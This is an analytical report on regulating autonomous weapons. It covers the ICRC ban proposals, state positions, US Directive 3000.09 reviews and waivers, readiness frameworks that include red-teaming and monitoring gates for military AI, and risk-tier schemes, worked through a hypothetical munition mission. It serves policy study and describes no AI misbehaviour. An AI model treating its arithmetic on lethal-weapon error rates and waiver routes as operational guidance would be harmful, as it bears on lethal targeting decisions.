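The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In its working paper, the ICRC proposed prohibiting weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any weapon whose target profile represents people. The ban would apply "in all circumstances", so a government could not avoid it by showing that its weapon has a low error rate.

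Part of the ICRC's argument is a prediction about how such weapons would perform, so evidence could weaken it. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapon would have to spare civilians and soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. If a weapon reliably recognised surrender under fire, the ICRC would have to explain why it should be banned while less discriminating weapons remained legal.

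Its other arguments depend less on performance. Police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law generally allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might copy or modify them, and the original manufacturer's tests would not show how a modified version behaves. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that better technology cannot remove the moral objection to letting software decide who dies.

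For weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out a bus that soldiers have borrowed, because it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but it was gone by July 2026.

Supporters of a treaty also argue that national rules are not enough. Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine international law. One army might take "control" to require a human supervisor while its opponent takes it to mean limits on how long and where a weapon operates, and both could claim to comply.

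### The case that existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for imposing more restrictions in advance. It agreed that human control helps ensure compliance but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Russia and the United States prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

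This side has a serious humanitarian argument. Russia claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm from attacks. If a weapon distinguished soldiers from civilians better than frightened soldiers do, an outright ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Existing law can deal with the worse weapons without prohibiting the better ones, because the rules of distinction and proportionality already apply to every attack.

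India argued that rules should keep pace with fast-changing technology without stigmatising it or impeding legitimate research, and noted that states face different security conditions. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument and did not want the text to require anyone to share source code or training data.

The United States placed more weight on learning from practice. It proposed setting up expert subgroups on legal and technical questions and holding voluntary exchanges in which states explain how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons. India made a similar suggestion. Such exchanges could expose weak national procedures sooner than a treaty could, if governments describe their procedures candidly.

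States agree that existing law applies, but they disagree about how. The United States itself listed this among the issues on which the group needs more time. Until states settle it, one government can call the test mission a lawful attack with limits set in advance, and another can call it indiscriminate, without either denying that the law applies. National guidelines do not resolve that disagreement. They could still improve practice in armies that take them seriously, but a voluntary exchange gives other states no right to see the test results behind a decision.

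### What a risk assessment could decide

A risk assessment can help where a rule depends on how a weapon behaves in a particular place. Checking a rule about the kind of target takes much less, often only a description of the target profile. The table applies the ICRC's proposals and provisions from the agreed text and the earlier drafts to the test mission.

| Provision | Status after September 2026 | How to apply it to the test mission |
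|---|---|---|
| Restriction on weapons that cannot comply with the law | Agreed | Estimate how many lorries the munitions might strike, then judge whether the law permits that risk |
| Understanding of the weapon's use and likely effects | Agreed | Compare the test conditions with the jamming, terrain and traffic in the area |
| Control and human judgement | Agreed, but open to different readings | Record who set which limits and on what evidence, then decide whether such limits are enough |
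| Ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon | In the draft at the start of the September session | Check what still works when jamming cuts the radio link |
| Ban on weapons that target people | ICRC proposal | Read the target profile, which describes launchers, so the ban does not apply |
| Only targets that are military by nature | ICRC proposal, present in earlier drafts | Classify the target, and launchers qualify |

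The two ICRC proposals would let the test mission go on to the next stage of scrutiny. If the brigade sent the munitions after soldiers on foot, the ban would rule out the mission before anyone measured an error rate. The restriction to targets that are military by nature would do the same if the munitions were sent after lorries carrying troops. Some cases would still need interpretation, such as a profile for motorcycles that might in practice recognise the shape of the rider.

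Neither proposal would protect the lorry drivers from a munition that mistakes their vehicles for launchers. That danger falls under the agreed restriction on weapons that cannot comply with the law, and to assess it the brigade needs an estimate of errors over the whole mission. The commander could not use the estimate to determine how many mistaken strikes would be excessive, because that depends on the military value of destroying the launchers.

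The draft requirement on deactivation combines both kinds of rule. Engineers can test whether a munition disarms itself after three hours or when it leaves its area. But if the rule means that a person must be able to stop the weapon in flight, the test mission breaks it because of the jamming, even if the munitions rarely mistake a lorry for a launcher.

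## The US review before an autonomous weapon is fielded

The United States already has the kind of national procedure that the UN text leaves to governments. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets out two senior reviews, one before full development and one before fielding, which means putting the weapon into operational use. The directive is internal Department of Defense policy, so the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it on its own authority.

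The directive does not ban any weapon outright. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office received the requests for review, told reporters this in January 2023, according to Breaking Defense. He added that the directive does not cover science and technology work, which includes laboratory research and early field experiments.

### Which weapons need a senior review

An autonomous weapon needs the senior review if it has not already passed one. This includes an ordinary weapon that engineers have modified to select its own targets. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. This rule was new in 2023, and Scharre (2023) calls it particularly consequential in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Scharre led the group that drafted the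 directive's first version in 2012.

Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by targeting only objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of electronic attack

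The department widened these exemptions in 2023. Scharre explains that the 2012 version exempted a supervised defensive weapon only if people were present at its location, so that someone could shut it down by hand. The services can now place such a weapon away from the people it defends, or on an uncrewed vessel, without senior review. Exempt weapons still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying weapons.

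The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the services intend to use them. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they could act autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them in that class. A loitering munition might avoid senior review because its manual tells operators to pick a target before launch, even if its software could find one on its own.

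Under the directive, any intended autonomous mode triggers the review, and commanders may not use an exempt weapon in a non-exempt way without specific approval. But the public cannot check how the Defense Department applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson would not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

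### Who approves, and on what evidence

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, are two of the three approving officials in both reviews. The table shows the third official and the main things all three must verify.

| | Before full development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
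| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Trials have demonstrated it with the actual controls, doctrine and training |
| Time and area | The weapon will attack within the intended limits, or else stop or ask its operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and reliability in such conditions |
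| Later problems | No separate item | Monitoring is in place, and engineers have shown they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

Only the first review treats risk to non-targets, such as the lorry drivers in the test mission, as a separate item. In the second, officials would have to find it in the test results. The directive requires testing to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, which includes strikes on people or objects the commander did not mean to target. A weapon that could kill many bystanders therefore needs stronger evidence than one that could not, but the directive sets no error rate for either.

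The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the three officials who conduct them. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive did not allow the legal review to be waived, but the 2023 version omits that exception. The military services have a separate duty to review the legality of every weapon, which the waiver clause does not mention. A weapon fielded under a waiver should therefore still have had a legal review, although the three officials might not have checked that it did. The clause sets no time limit on a waiver.

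### Judgement instead of control

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has kept this wording since 2012, and Scharre describes it as a centrepiece of the American position at the UN. The directive's glossary does not define the phrase.

The directive also does not explain why it refers to judgement rather than control, but the practical difference suggests a reason. A commander can exercise judgement before launch, by choosing the type of target, the area and the time, and then have no way to intervene. Requiring control more readily implies that someone can steer or stop the weapon. By requiring judgement instead, the department keeps the option of using weapons that work without a radio link. The word "appropriate" lets the department set different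 requirements for a missile defence system and a munition that searches for vehicles to attack.

Choosing the word "judgement" over "control" also has some merit, because the person in Horowitz and Scharre's light-bulb example controls the weapon but exercises no judgement. However, the directive sets no minimum for what counts as "appropriate". If three officials decide that it is appropriate for people to make every decision before launch, the directive offers no clear basis for telling them they are wrong.

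### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

Under the 2012 version, testing, training and doctrine had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected against an adapting enemy, finished attacks within the intended time and resisted failure. Since 2023 these measures have instead had to "provide sufficient confidence" of this, which Scharre calls "a softer requirement".

Testing cannot guarantee how a weapon will behave in every battle, so no programme could meet the old standard, "ensure". The new standard, "sufficient confidence", is more realistic, but it also makes objections harder to sustain. Previously, a critic could point to a plausible failure that nobody had ruled out. The critic must now also argue that the failure is likely or serious enough to matter, and the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

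The service that wants the weapon still formally bears the burden of proof and must submit the weapon to the three officials for approval. The department did lower the standard of proof, but inconsistently, because the directive's section on testing still gives its purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

Other changes made the review stricter. Weapons must now stay within an intended area as well as an intended time frame, and the services must watch for changes that call for new tests. The directive also requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre expects this work to help determine how safe a weapon needs to be. Without such a threshold, the three officials decide what counts as "sufficient."

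### The test mission under the directive

The brigade's munitions need the senior review. They select their own targets, use lethal force and have no supervisor, so no exemption applies.

Suppose the officials approved the munitions after trials under jamming in open country with little traffic. The commander could then trust that the munitions have a lawful use, that they disarm themselves when their time runs out, and that their operators are trained. The reviewers should also have considered jamming, because the directive lists it among the causes of failure, along with decoys and unanticipated situations.

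Losing the radio link would not necessarily rule out approval. The directive requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, and the department's AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Neither explicitly requires that a person be able to do this in flight, so a munition that disarms itself on leaving its area might comply. That would not protect a lorry driver inside the area, because a munition that misidentified the lorry as a launcher would not detect the error.

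The approval is a much weaker guide to the risk of a mistaken strike among the 400 lorries. Suppose the munition mistakes a lorry for a launcher once in 10,000 looks, and the officials accepted that error rate for an area with 20 lorries. If each of the ten munitions looked at every lorry once and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken strike would be about 2 per cent. With 400 lorries it would be about 33 per cent, even though the weapon and its approval would be the same.

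Commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval, so the brigade has to decide whether these cover busy roads. The directive does not specify how much traffic makes an environment substantially different. It is also unclear whether an unmodified weapon needs a new review when only its surroundings change.

If the roads are covered, the commander must still judge whether the attack would be proportionate. For that decision, the directive mainly requires "appropriate care" and compliance with the law and the rules of engagement. Some critics consider this too little guidance on using a weapon.

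### The push for faster adoption

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until early September, to issue an update and called for annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. No updated version appeared to be public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

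The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, set out its push for speed in a January 2026 AI strategy, arguing partly that opponents will not wait. In targeting doctrine revised that April, the department wrote that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also acknowledged serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

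Cost is another reason. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth argues that cheap, mass-produced drones can defeat expensive older weapons, and in September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the drones' adoption. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners aim to have an initial version of the command working by 1 October 2027. They will also develop a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee's defence bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests.

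Hegseth's September memo on defences against drones shows how the concern for speed can shift the burden of proof. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, any refusal must come with a signed explanation, and lawyers should complete weapons reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. The memo does not apply to weapons like the brigade's munitions. If a similar rule did, an official who doubted the evidence about lorries would have to justify holding the munitions back.

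Critics of a faster process include Senator Ruben Gallego, whose office published his warning against any revision that shortens testing, reduces safeguards or limits human judgement. In his letter to the department, Gallego (2026) also asked whether the group developing its autonomous weapons had staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm.

Some evidence suggests that the department already struggles to follow its own guidelines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps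 teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

The sample is small and includes tools that are not weapons, and some of the projects were early, so the survey does not show that any weapon passed its review improperly. But the directive makes monitoring a condition of fielding, and the three senior officials can hardly verify that condition if a project's own staff don't know whether monitoring will happen.

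### The disagreement with Anthropic

The department also wants its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the department's response in February and March 2026 as unprecedented coercion. Anthropic sued, but a US appeals court upheld the department's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

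The department wanted to keep the full capabilities of the models available. A reasonable argument for its position is that elected governments and their officers should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a commander should not depend on a supplier's permission. The June memorandum gave the department more leverage. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

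The main technical argument for a safeguard like Anthropic's is that current AI models are too unreliable to select targets without a person who can catch their mistakes. A supplier may know its model's weaknesses better than the officials who review the weapon. Its contract can also set a limit that the directive does not, because the directive permits fully autonomous weapons that pass the reviews and allows the department to waive those reviews. But a contract that excludes all fully autonomous weapons would exclude even one that had performed well in trials, and the supplier may know little about the missions it is ruling out.

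### A minimum set by Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The department could not change this minimum. Commanders could waive it when a mission made that necessary, provided Congress was notified. Weapons for time-critical defence would be excluded.

The group isn't opposed to military AI and accepts that it can process more data than people can, speed up decisions and keep weapons working when communications fail. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, published on the group's website, Rocco welcomed the order to update the directive.

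It argues for a minimum partly because machine-learning systems can fail without warning in conditions that differ from their training data. Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, had trained mainly on data from the American campaign in Afghanistan. It was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until its developers added images from there.

After the first of the two mistaken Patriot shootings in 2003, the army kept launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. An officer later ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, but the system automatically fired at the second aircraft. Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes that nominal supervision is not enough and that people need time to understand what the machine is about to do.

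The figure of five seconds has weaker support. The group cites research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to form minimal awareness of a situation and gain little after about seven. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, a very different task from deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher. The group also argues that Patriot operators with less than ten seconds could not meaningfully review the system's choices, which suggests that five seconds would often be too short. The group describes five seconds as a precondition for human judgement that does not guarantee it.

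Nobody could use the five seconds in the test mission, because jamming cuts the link. The group calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. Its rule would forbid the attack unless a commander issued a waiver, which would leave a record of who chose to forgo human approval. But the commander granting the waiver might be the one who wants the launchers destroyed. The proposal also does not require an estimate of how many lorries the munitions might hit.

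The group's second proposal might protect the lorry drivers better. Before winning a contract, a supplier would have to show that its system met standards for robustness, human oversight and explainability. The supplier would record the results in a "model card" that lists the training data and its gaps, the conditions tested, known failures and unsuitable uses. Before launch, a commander could then check whether anyone had tested the munition among lorries that resemble launchers.

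## A readiness framework for military AI

Checking whether a munition was tested among lorries is part of judging whether the weapon is ready for the mission. Engineers have long graded new technology on a scale of technology readiness levels, but the scale suits hardware better than software that learns from examples. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose five further criteria for military AI. Their list is a good guide to what a commander should want to know, but for most of the criteria they don't specify what counts as a pass.

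### Technology readiness levels

NASA devised the levels in the 1970s for space technology, and the US Air Force and the European Space Agency later adopted them, according to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022). The table condenses the US Department of Defense's definitions (2010) and adds an invented example for each level, based on the munitions in the test mission.

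| Level | What the developers have shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | A paper on recognising vehicles by their shape and heat |
| 2 | A possible application | A proposal to find launchers this way |
| 3 | Proof of concept for critical functions | Software picks launchers out of a small set of pictures |
| 4 | Basic components work together in a laboratory | The sensor and software work on a bench |
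| 5 | Components work in a simulated environment with realistic support | They process simulated flights |
| 6 | A representative prototype works in a relevant environment | A prototype finds launchers in a detailed simulation |
| 7 | A prototype close to the final design works in an operational environment | A prototype finds launchers on a desert range |
| 8 | The finished system works under expected conditions | The production model passes its trials |
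| 9 | The finished system works under mission conditions | It succeeds in operational trials or combat |

Level 7 is a major step because the prototype has left the laboratory, but one successful demonstration in one operational environment can be enough to reach it. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI system can pass such a demonstration and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

The munition may have learned to rely on the desert background, as the wolf-recognising software relied on snow. A trial on a desert range won't reveal this if the training pictures came from deserts too. If the range has no lorries, the trial also won't test whether the munition can tell a lorry from a launcher.

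Hardware can fail in untested conditions too, but engineers can usually predict more of its behaviour. The exit criteria for levels 3 to 8 of NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* all require test results that agree with predictions. An engineer who knows the strength of a wing can calculate roughly what load will break it, but has no comparably reliable way to calculate which scene will make the software mistake a lorry for a launcher.

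A higher level does not fully solve the problem. Level 8 requires tests under expected conditions, but the testers decide which conditions to expect. Lavin (2020) complained that developers typically train and test machine-learning models on only a few curated datasets. Even a level 9 munition with a good record in a desert war might never have flown over a busy road.

### Alignment and justified confidence

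Browne is a US Air Force test pilot, and Bailey heads a department at the National Intelligence University in Washington. They want evaluators to judge an AI system on five criteria as well as on its technical maturity. The system must meet a minimum standard on each criterion before full deployment. They wrote mainly about narrow AI that performs specific tasks under human supervision, but they also name autonomous weapons as a case for applying the framework in full.

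The first gate is alignment, meaning that the system's goals, behaviour and outputs match the commander's aims, ethical limits and rules of engagement. A loitering munition, for example, must comply with no-strike zones and ceasefires. The main evidence would come from red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke forbidden behaviour, and the system fails if they ever succeed. A panel of experts could also examine the design and the logs for signs that the system is pursuing the wrong goal.

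Browne and Bailey admit that someone must decide how much alignment is enough, and that complete assurance is arguably impossible in an open-ended environment. Tight constraints may also make a system less effective. But part of this gate is fairly easy to test for a munition with a single task. Engineers can fly it towards the edge of its area hundreds of times and see whether it ever crosses.

Justified confidence means having evidence that the system works reliably and within acceptable risk, and knowing how it fails. Testers would measure false alarms, missed targets and how often the system fails across many scenarios, including some where an enemy tries to confuse it. They would also test it with the people who will use it. Browne and Bailey concede that some of the ways a system can fail will remain unknown. Testing is also slow and expensive, since an AI system may need thousands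 of simulated sorties.

Browne and Bailey write that whether an error rate of, for example, 5 per cent is tolerable depends partly on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. It also depends on what the system will encounter. In the test mission there are a hundred lorries for every launcher, so a munition that recognised every launcher but mistook 5 per cent of lorries for launchers would strike about five lorries for every launcher.

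One proposed safeguard is for engineers to prove mathematically, for some components, that a weapon will not fire unless it classifies the target as hostile with more than 99 per cent confidence. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because the proof would cover the rule for firing but not the accuracy of the classification. Recognition software can assign a very high confidence score to a wrong answer, particularly when an image shows something missing from its training data.

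### Governance, data and people

Governance covers who is accountable for the system, who tracks changes to its software, and who monitors its performance and responds when it goes wrong. Evidence might include an independent audit, a legal review, a way to shut the system down, and a contract that lets the military inspect and update the software. Browne and Bailey suggest a review board to check all this before deployment, like the boards that decide whether an aircraft is ready to fly.

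This gate matters partly because retraining can change a system after it has passed. Hobbs and colleagues summarise a scale for machine learning on which any change to a deployed system sends it back to level 7. Browne and Bailey want continuous monitoring and a reassessment when a new kind of failure appears, but they don't set a fixed level to return to. They acknowledge that governance slows projects, that its quality is hard to measure, and that a programme can have every formal process in place and merely be ticking boxes.

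For data readiness, evaluators examine whether the training and test data are accurate, varied and similar enough to mission conditions. They check which terrains, times of day and enemy tactics the data cover, what gaps are known, and whether new data will arrive from the field. A drone trained only on summer images would score low for winter operations. Unlike a technology readiness level, the rating is therefore specific to the conditions of use.

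Combat data are scarce, and simulated data may not match reality. Browne and Bailey would give a moderate rating to a system that learned mostly from simulation, and require its developers to validate it on real data as soon as possible. The first realistic data on a new weapon may come from combat, too late to inform the decision to deploy it. Even with good coverage, it is unclear how well data can predict a system's behaviour in war.

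Human readiness is how prepared the operators, commanders and support staff are. They need to know what the system can do and where it fails, so that they neither trust it blindly nor ignore it. Evidence could come from exercises, surveys, and simulator tests in which operators must respond correctly. Browne and Bailey admit that such assessments can be subjective. The assessments also come late, because people need the actual system or a good simulator to train on. The minimum Browne and Bailey would accept before the first deployment is trained key personnel and a first set of tactics.

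The Department of Defense uses "human readiness level" differently from Browne and Bailey, who assess how ready the people are. Its nine-level standard, adopted in August 2025, rates how ready a technology is for people to use safely and effectively (Department of Defense, 2025). A munition could reach a high level on that scale after trials with other soldiers, even if this brigade's operators had never used it.

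The department's standard also defines the human readiness levels without giving evaluators a process for generating the data behind a rating, as Handley notes in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, adapt the standard to AI by setting a technical and a social requirement at every level. Their worked example is software that ranks maintenance jobs, and its mistakes have very different consequences from a mistaken strike.

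### How the gates combine

Browne and Bailey consider a system fully ready, the equivalent of level 9, only if it is satisfactory at all five gates, so a high score at one does not make up for a low score at another. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (Guinard, 2026) applies a similar idea to prompts, the written instructions people give to AI models. It combines a nine-level scale with minimum scores, so that a good total can't offset one weak property.

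Browne and Bailey say that a low score on a criterion such as alignment or confidence should sometimes stop deployment until the developers have fixed the problem. In other cases, urgent need may justify deploying a system that only partly meets one criterion, if decision-makers know about the shortfall and take steps to reduce the risk, such as forbidding the system's use in certain conditions. Leaders may also waive the requirement that a system be explainable if they accept the drawbacks.

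Browne and Bailey do not specify how low a score has to be to stop deployment, or whether urgent need can excuse a failure of alignment or confidence. They also do not name the official who may grant the exception, whereas the US directive names the official who can waive its senior reviews.

The gates also overlap. Browne and Bailey describe a vision system that works in laboratory lighting but fails at dusk. Evaluators could discover the fault by noticing that the training data contain few pictures taken at dusk, or by running trials at dusk. Officials might excuse the first finding as a gap in data readiness if the need were urgent, but the second would be a failure of confidence and a stronger reason to stop. A programme manager in a hurry would therefore have a reason to admit the gap in the data and skip the trials. Browne and Bailey want an independent team to do the assessment, which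 would make this harder.

### The missing thresholds and trials

The gates have few firm pass marks. Browne and Bailey would hold back a system that "hallucinates", or makes up information, in 10 per cent of trials, but they do not say what rate would be acceptable. Their suggested training milestone gives the share of operators who must have qualified only as "X%". Neither data readiness nor human readiness has numbered levels, although both have "level" in their names.

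The framework's lack of a common error threshold is understandable, because an error rate that is tolerable in software that orders spare parts could be disastrous in a weapon. But the framework could have required each programme to set its own threshold before testing began. Officials would then find it harder to look at the results first and then decide that they were good enough.

The Pentagon has few thresholds that the framework could use. It lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that developers of military AI have been replacing traditional safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives, which lowers safety thresholds to speed up adoption. The paper is about foundation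 models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, but its warning applies here too. Without a numerical threshold, "justified confidence" could become a lower standard than the ones safety engineers already use.

Minimum readiness levels are workable elsewhere in defence. The magazine Defense Acquisition (2025) describes how a US defence innovation office set minimum entry and exit levels for its projects, using a framework that combines several readiness scales. However, the framework is not specific to AI, and the office had project teams assess themselves when they applied.

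Browne and Bailey also report no field trial, but they argue that the framework is feasible because the necessary tools and test facilities exist or are under development. In *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024) applied an earlier version to hypothetical systems and found that those with high technology readiness levels often fell short on the AI criteria. Because the systems were hypothetical, this illustrates the argument but does not show how often real programmes have the problem. There appears to be no later published test of the framework, and no sign that any military has adopted it.

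### Separate ratings for capability and trust

A group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had already produced readiness levels for autonomous spacecraft. The Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, which Hobbs and colleagues set out in 2022, give a system one rating from 1 to 9 for capability and another for trust.

The capability rating depends on how well tests have shown that the system performs correctly, how thoroughly developers have tried it in its intended environment, how mature the software is, and how well it works with its operators. The trust rating depends on who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. This is the designer at levels 1 and 2, a tester at levels 3 and 4, and an operator from level 5 onward, first in simulation and later in real operating conditions. At level 8, those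 conditions include ones known to cause errors, and level 9 requires acceptance by the whole community of operators.

Comparing two ratings can reveal when people trust a system more than its capability warrants, or when they distrust a system that works. A single score would hide both problems. Browne and Bailey also worry about misplaced trust, but they don't offer two ratings to compare.

Hobbs and colleagues describe ways to build trust without taking the full risk. Operators can let the software make decisions but not act on them, then check what it decided. Two satellites can fly 50 km apart while their software operates as if they were 1 km apart. An army could similarly fly its munitions without warheads over roads at home and record every lorry they would have struck. The flights would provide evidence for the confidence gate, new pictures for the data gate, and practice for the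 operators.

Operators can all agree on a trust rating and still be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues recognise that the surrounding community's safety may be at stake, but nobody outside the programme has a say in the rating. The capability levels also appear to contain a copying error. The software requirement at level 7 repeats the one at level 3, which makes it less demanding than the one at level 6. Hobbs and colleagues call the scale a starting point, illustrate it with a hypothetical docking mission, and ask readers to report how it works in practice.

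### The test mission at the five gates

Suppose the brigade's munitions have reached level 8 after trials under jamming, in open country with little traffic. The table lists what the brigade could show at each gate and what would be missing.

| Gate | What the brigade can show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The munitions stay inside their area and disarm after three hours | A way to make them obey a ceasefire that begins after launch |
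| Justified confidence | Good results against launchers in open country | The rate at which they mistake lorries for launchers |
| Governance | A legal review, software records and an accountable commander | A way to shut the munitions down in flight or monitor what they do |
| Data readiness | Many pictures of launchers in open country | Pictures of local lorries, especially those that resemble launchers |
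| Human readiness | Trained operators and a commander who knows the test conditions | The ability to step in if a munition behaves unexpectedly |

The missing error rate should be enough to stop the mission. The brigade's army could estimate it with flights over busy roads at home. If those flights suggested one error in 10,000 looks, the rate used earlier, the mission would have the same one-in-three chance of a mistaken strike. Two commanders could both follow the framework and still disagree about whether destroying the launchers justifies that risk.

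Jamming leaves gaps that more testing cannot fill. Browne and Bailey say that a system is fully ready only if people can intervene or shut it down when it behaves unusually. Taken literally, this means no munition out of radio contact could ever be fully ready, however accurate it was. The brigade could launch only under the exception for urgent need, and an army that relied on such munitions would be using the exception all the time. To avoid that, the army would have to decide whether automatic disarming is an adequate substitute for a person who can intervene.

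If the launchers were already shooting down aircraft, the brigade would have a strong claim to the exception, but it would still need to reduce the risk to the lorry drivers. It could wait until night, when the roads are emptier. But if the munitions were trained only on daytime pictures, attacking at night would lower their data readiness, and the error rate from daytime flights would no longer reliably predict their error rate at night.

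## Schemes that sort autonomous weapons into risk tiers

Browne and Bailey's gates are much the same for every military AI system. A tier scheme instead sorts systems by risk and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones. The European Union regulates civilian AI this way, but its AI Act excludes military systems. Ravi Panwar, a retired Indian general, argues that a single set of rules for all military AI would be too lenient for the riskiest systems and too strict for the safest.

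Some schemes rate a type of weapon, while others rate a particular use of AI or a particular mission, so the same munition can be high-risk in one scheme and low-risk in another.

### Tiers for types of weapon

In a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (Panwar, 2024), Panwar proposes five levels, three for weapons and two for software that supports decisions. He rates a weapon by the harm that a malfunction could do, and not by the technology inside it. The rating depends on five properties:

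- whether the weapon works as a single platform, as part of a network or as a swarm
- whether it is semi-autonomous, fully autonomous, or fully autonomous and still learning during use
- whether it is non-lethal, lethal or designed to seek out people
- whether it can attack or only defend
- whether it is nuclear

Panwar uses rules of thumb to reduce the 108 possible combinations of these properties to ten classes of weapon. A fully autonomous weapon is normally rated high-risk. The rating drops to medium if the weapon can only defend, and rises to unacceptable if it is nuclear, seeks out people or keeps learning during use.

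Shanahan adapted this model in the framework he published on the law blog Opinio Juris in April 2024, after unofficial talks among military, diplomatic, legal and other specialists from several countries. The table compares the two versions.

| Level | Panwar | Shanahan | What the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unacceptable: fully autonomous weapons that are nuclear, seek out people or keep learning during use | Excessive: AI that replaces human judgement in launching nuclear weapons, and possibly lethal weapons that keep learning during use | No development (Panwar), or a temporary or permanent ban on use or even development (Shanahan) |
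| 2 | High: most other fully autonomous weapons, swarms, and semi-autonomous nuclear weapons | High: for example, a self-contained lethal weapon that is fully autonomous | Rigorous testing and the strictest safeguards for any permitted weapon |
| 3 | Medium: other semi-autonomous weapons and purely defensive autonomous ones | Medium: for example, purely defensive autonomous weapons | Rigorous testing and less strict safeguards |
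| 4 | Software that supports critical decisions, such as how to attack | The same | Explanations that commanders can follow (Panwar), or thorough testing (Shanahan) |
| 5 | Other decision-support software, such as for logistics | The same, such as for personnel or finance | Voluntary codes of conduct (Panwar), or sufficient testing (Shanahan) |

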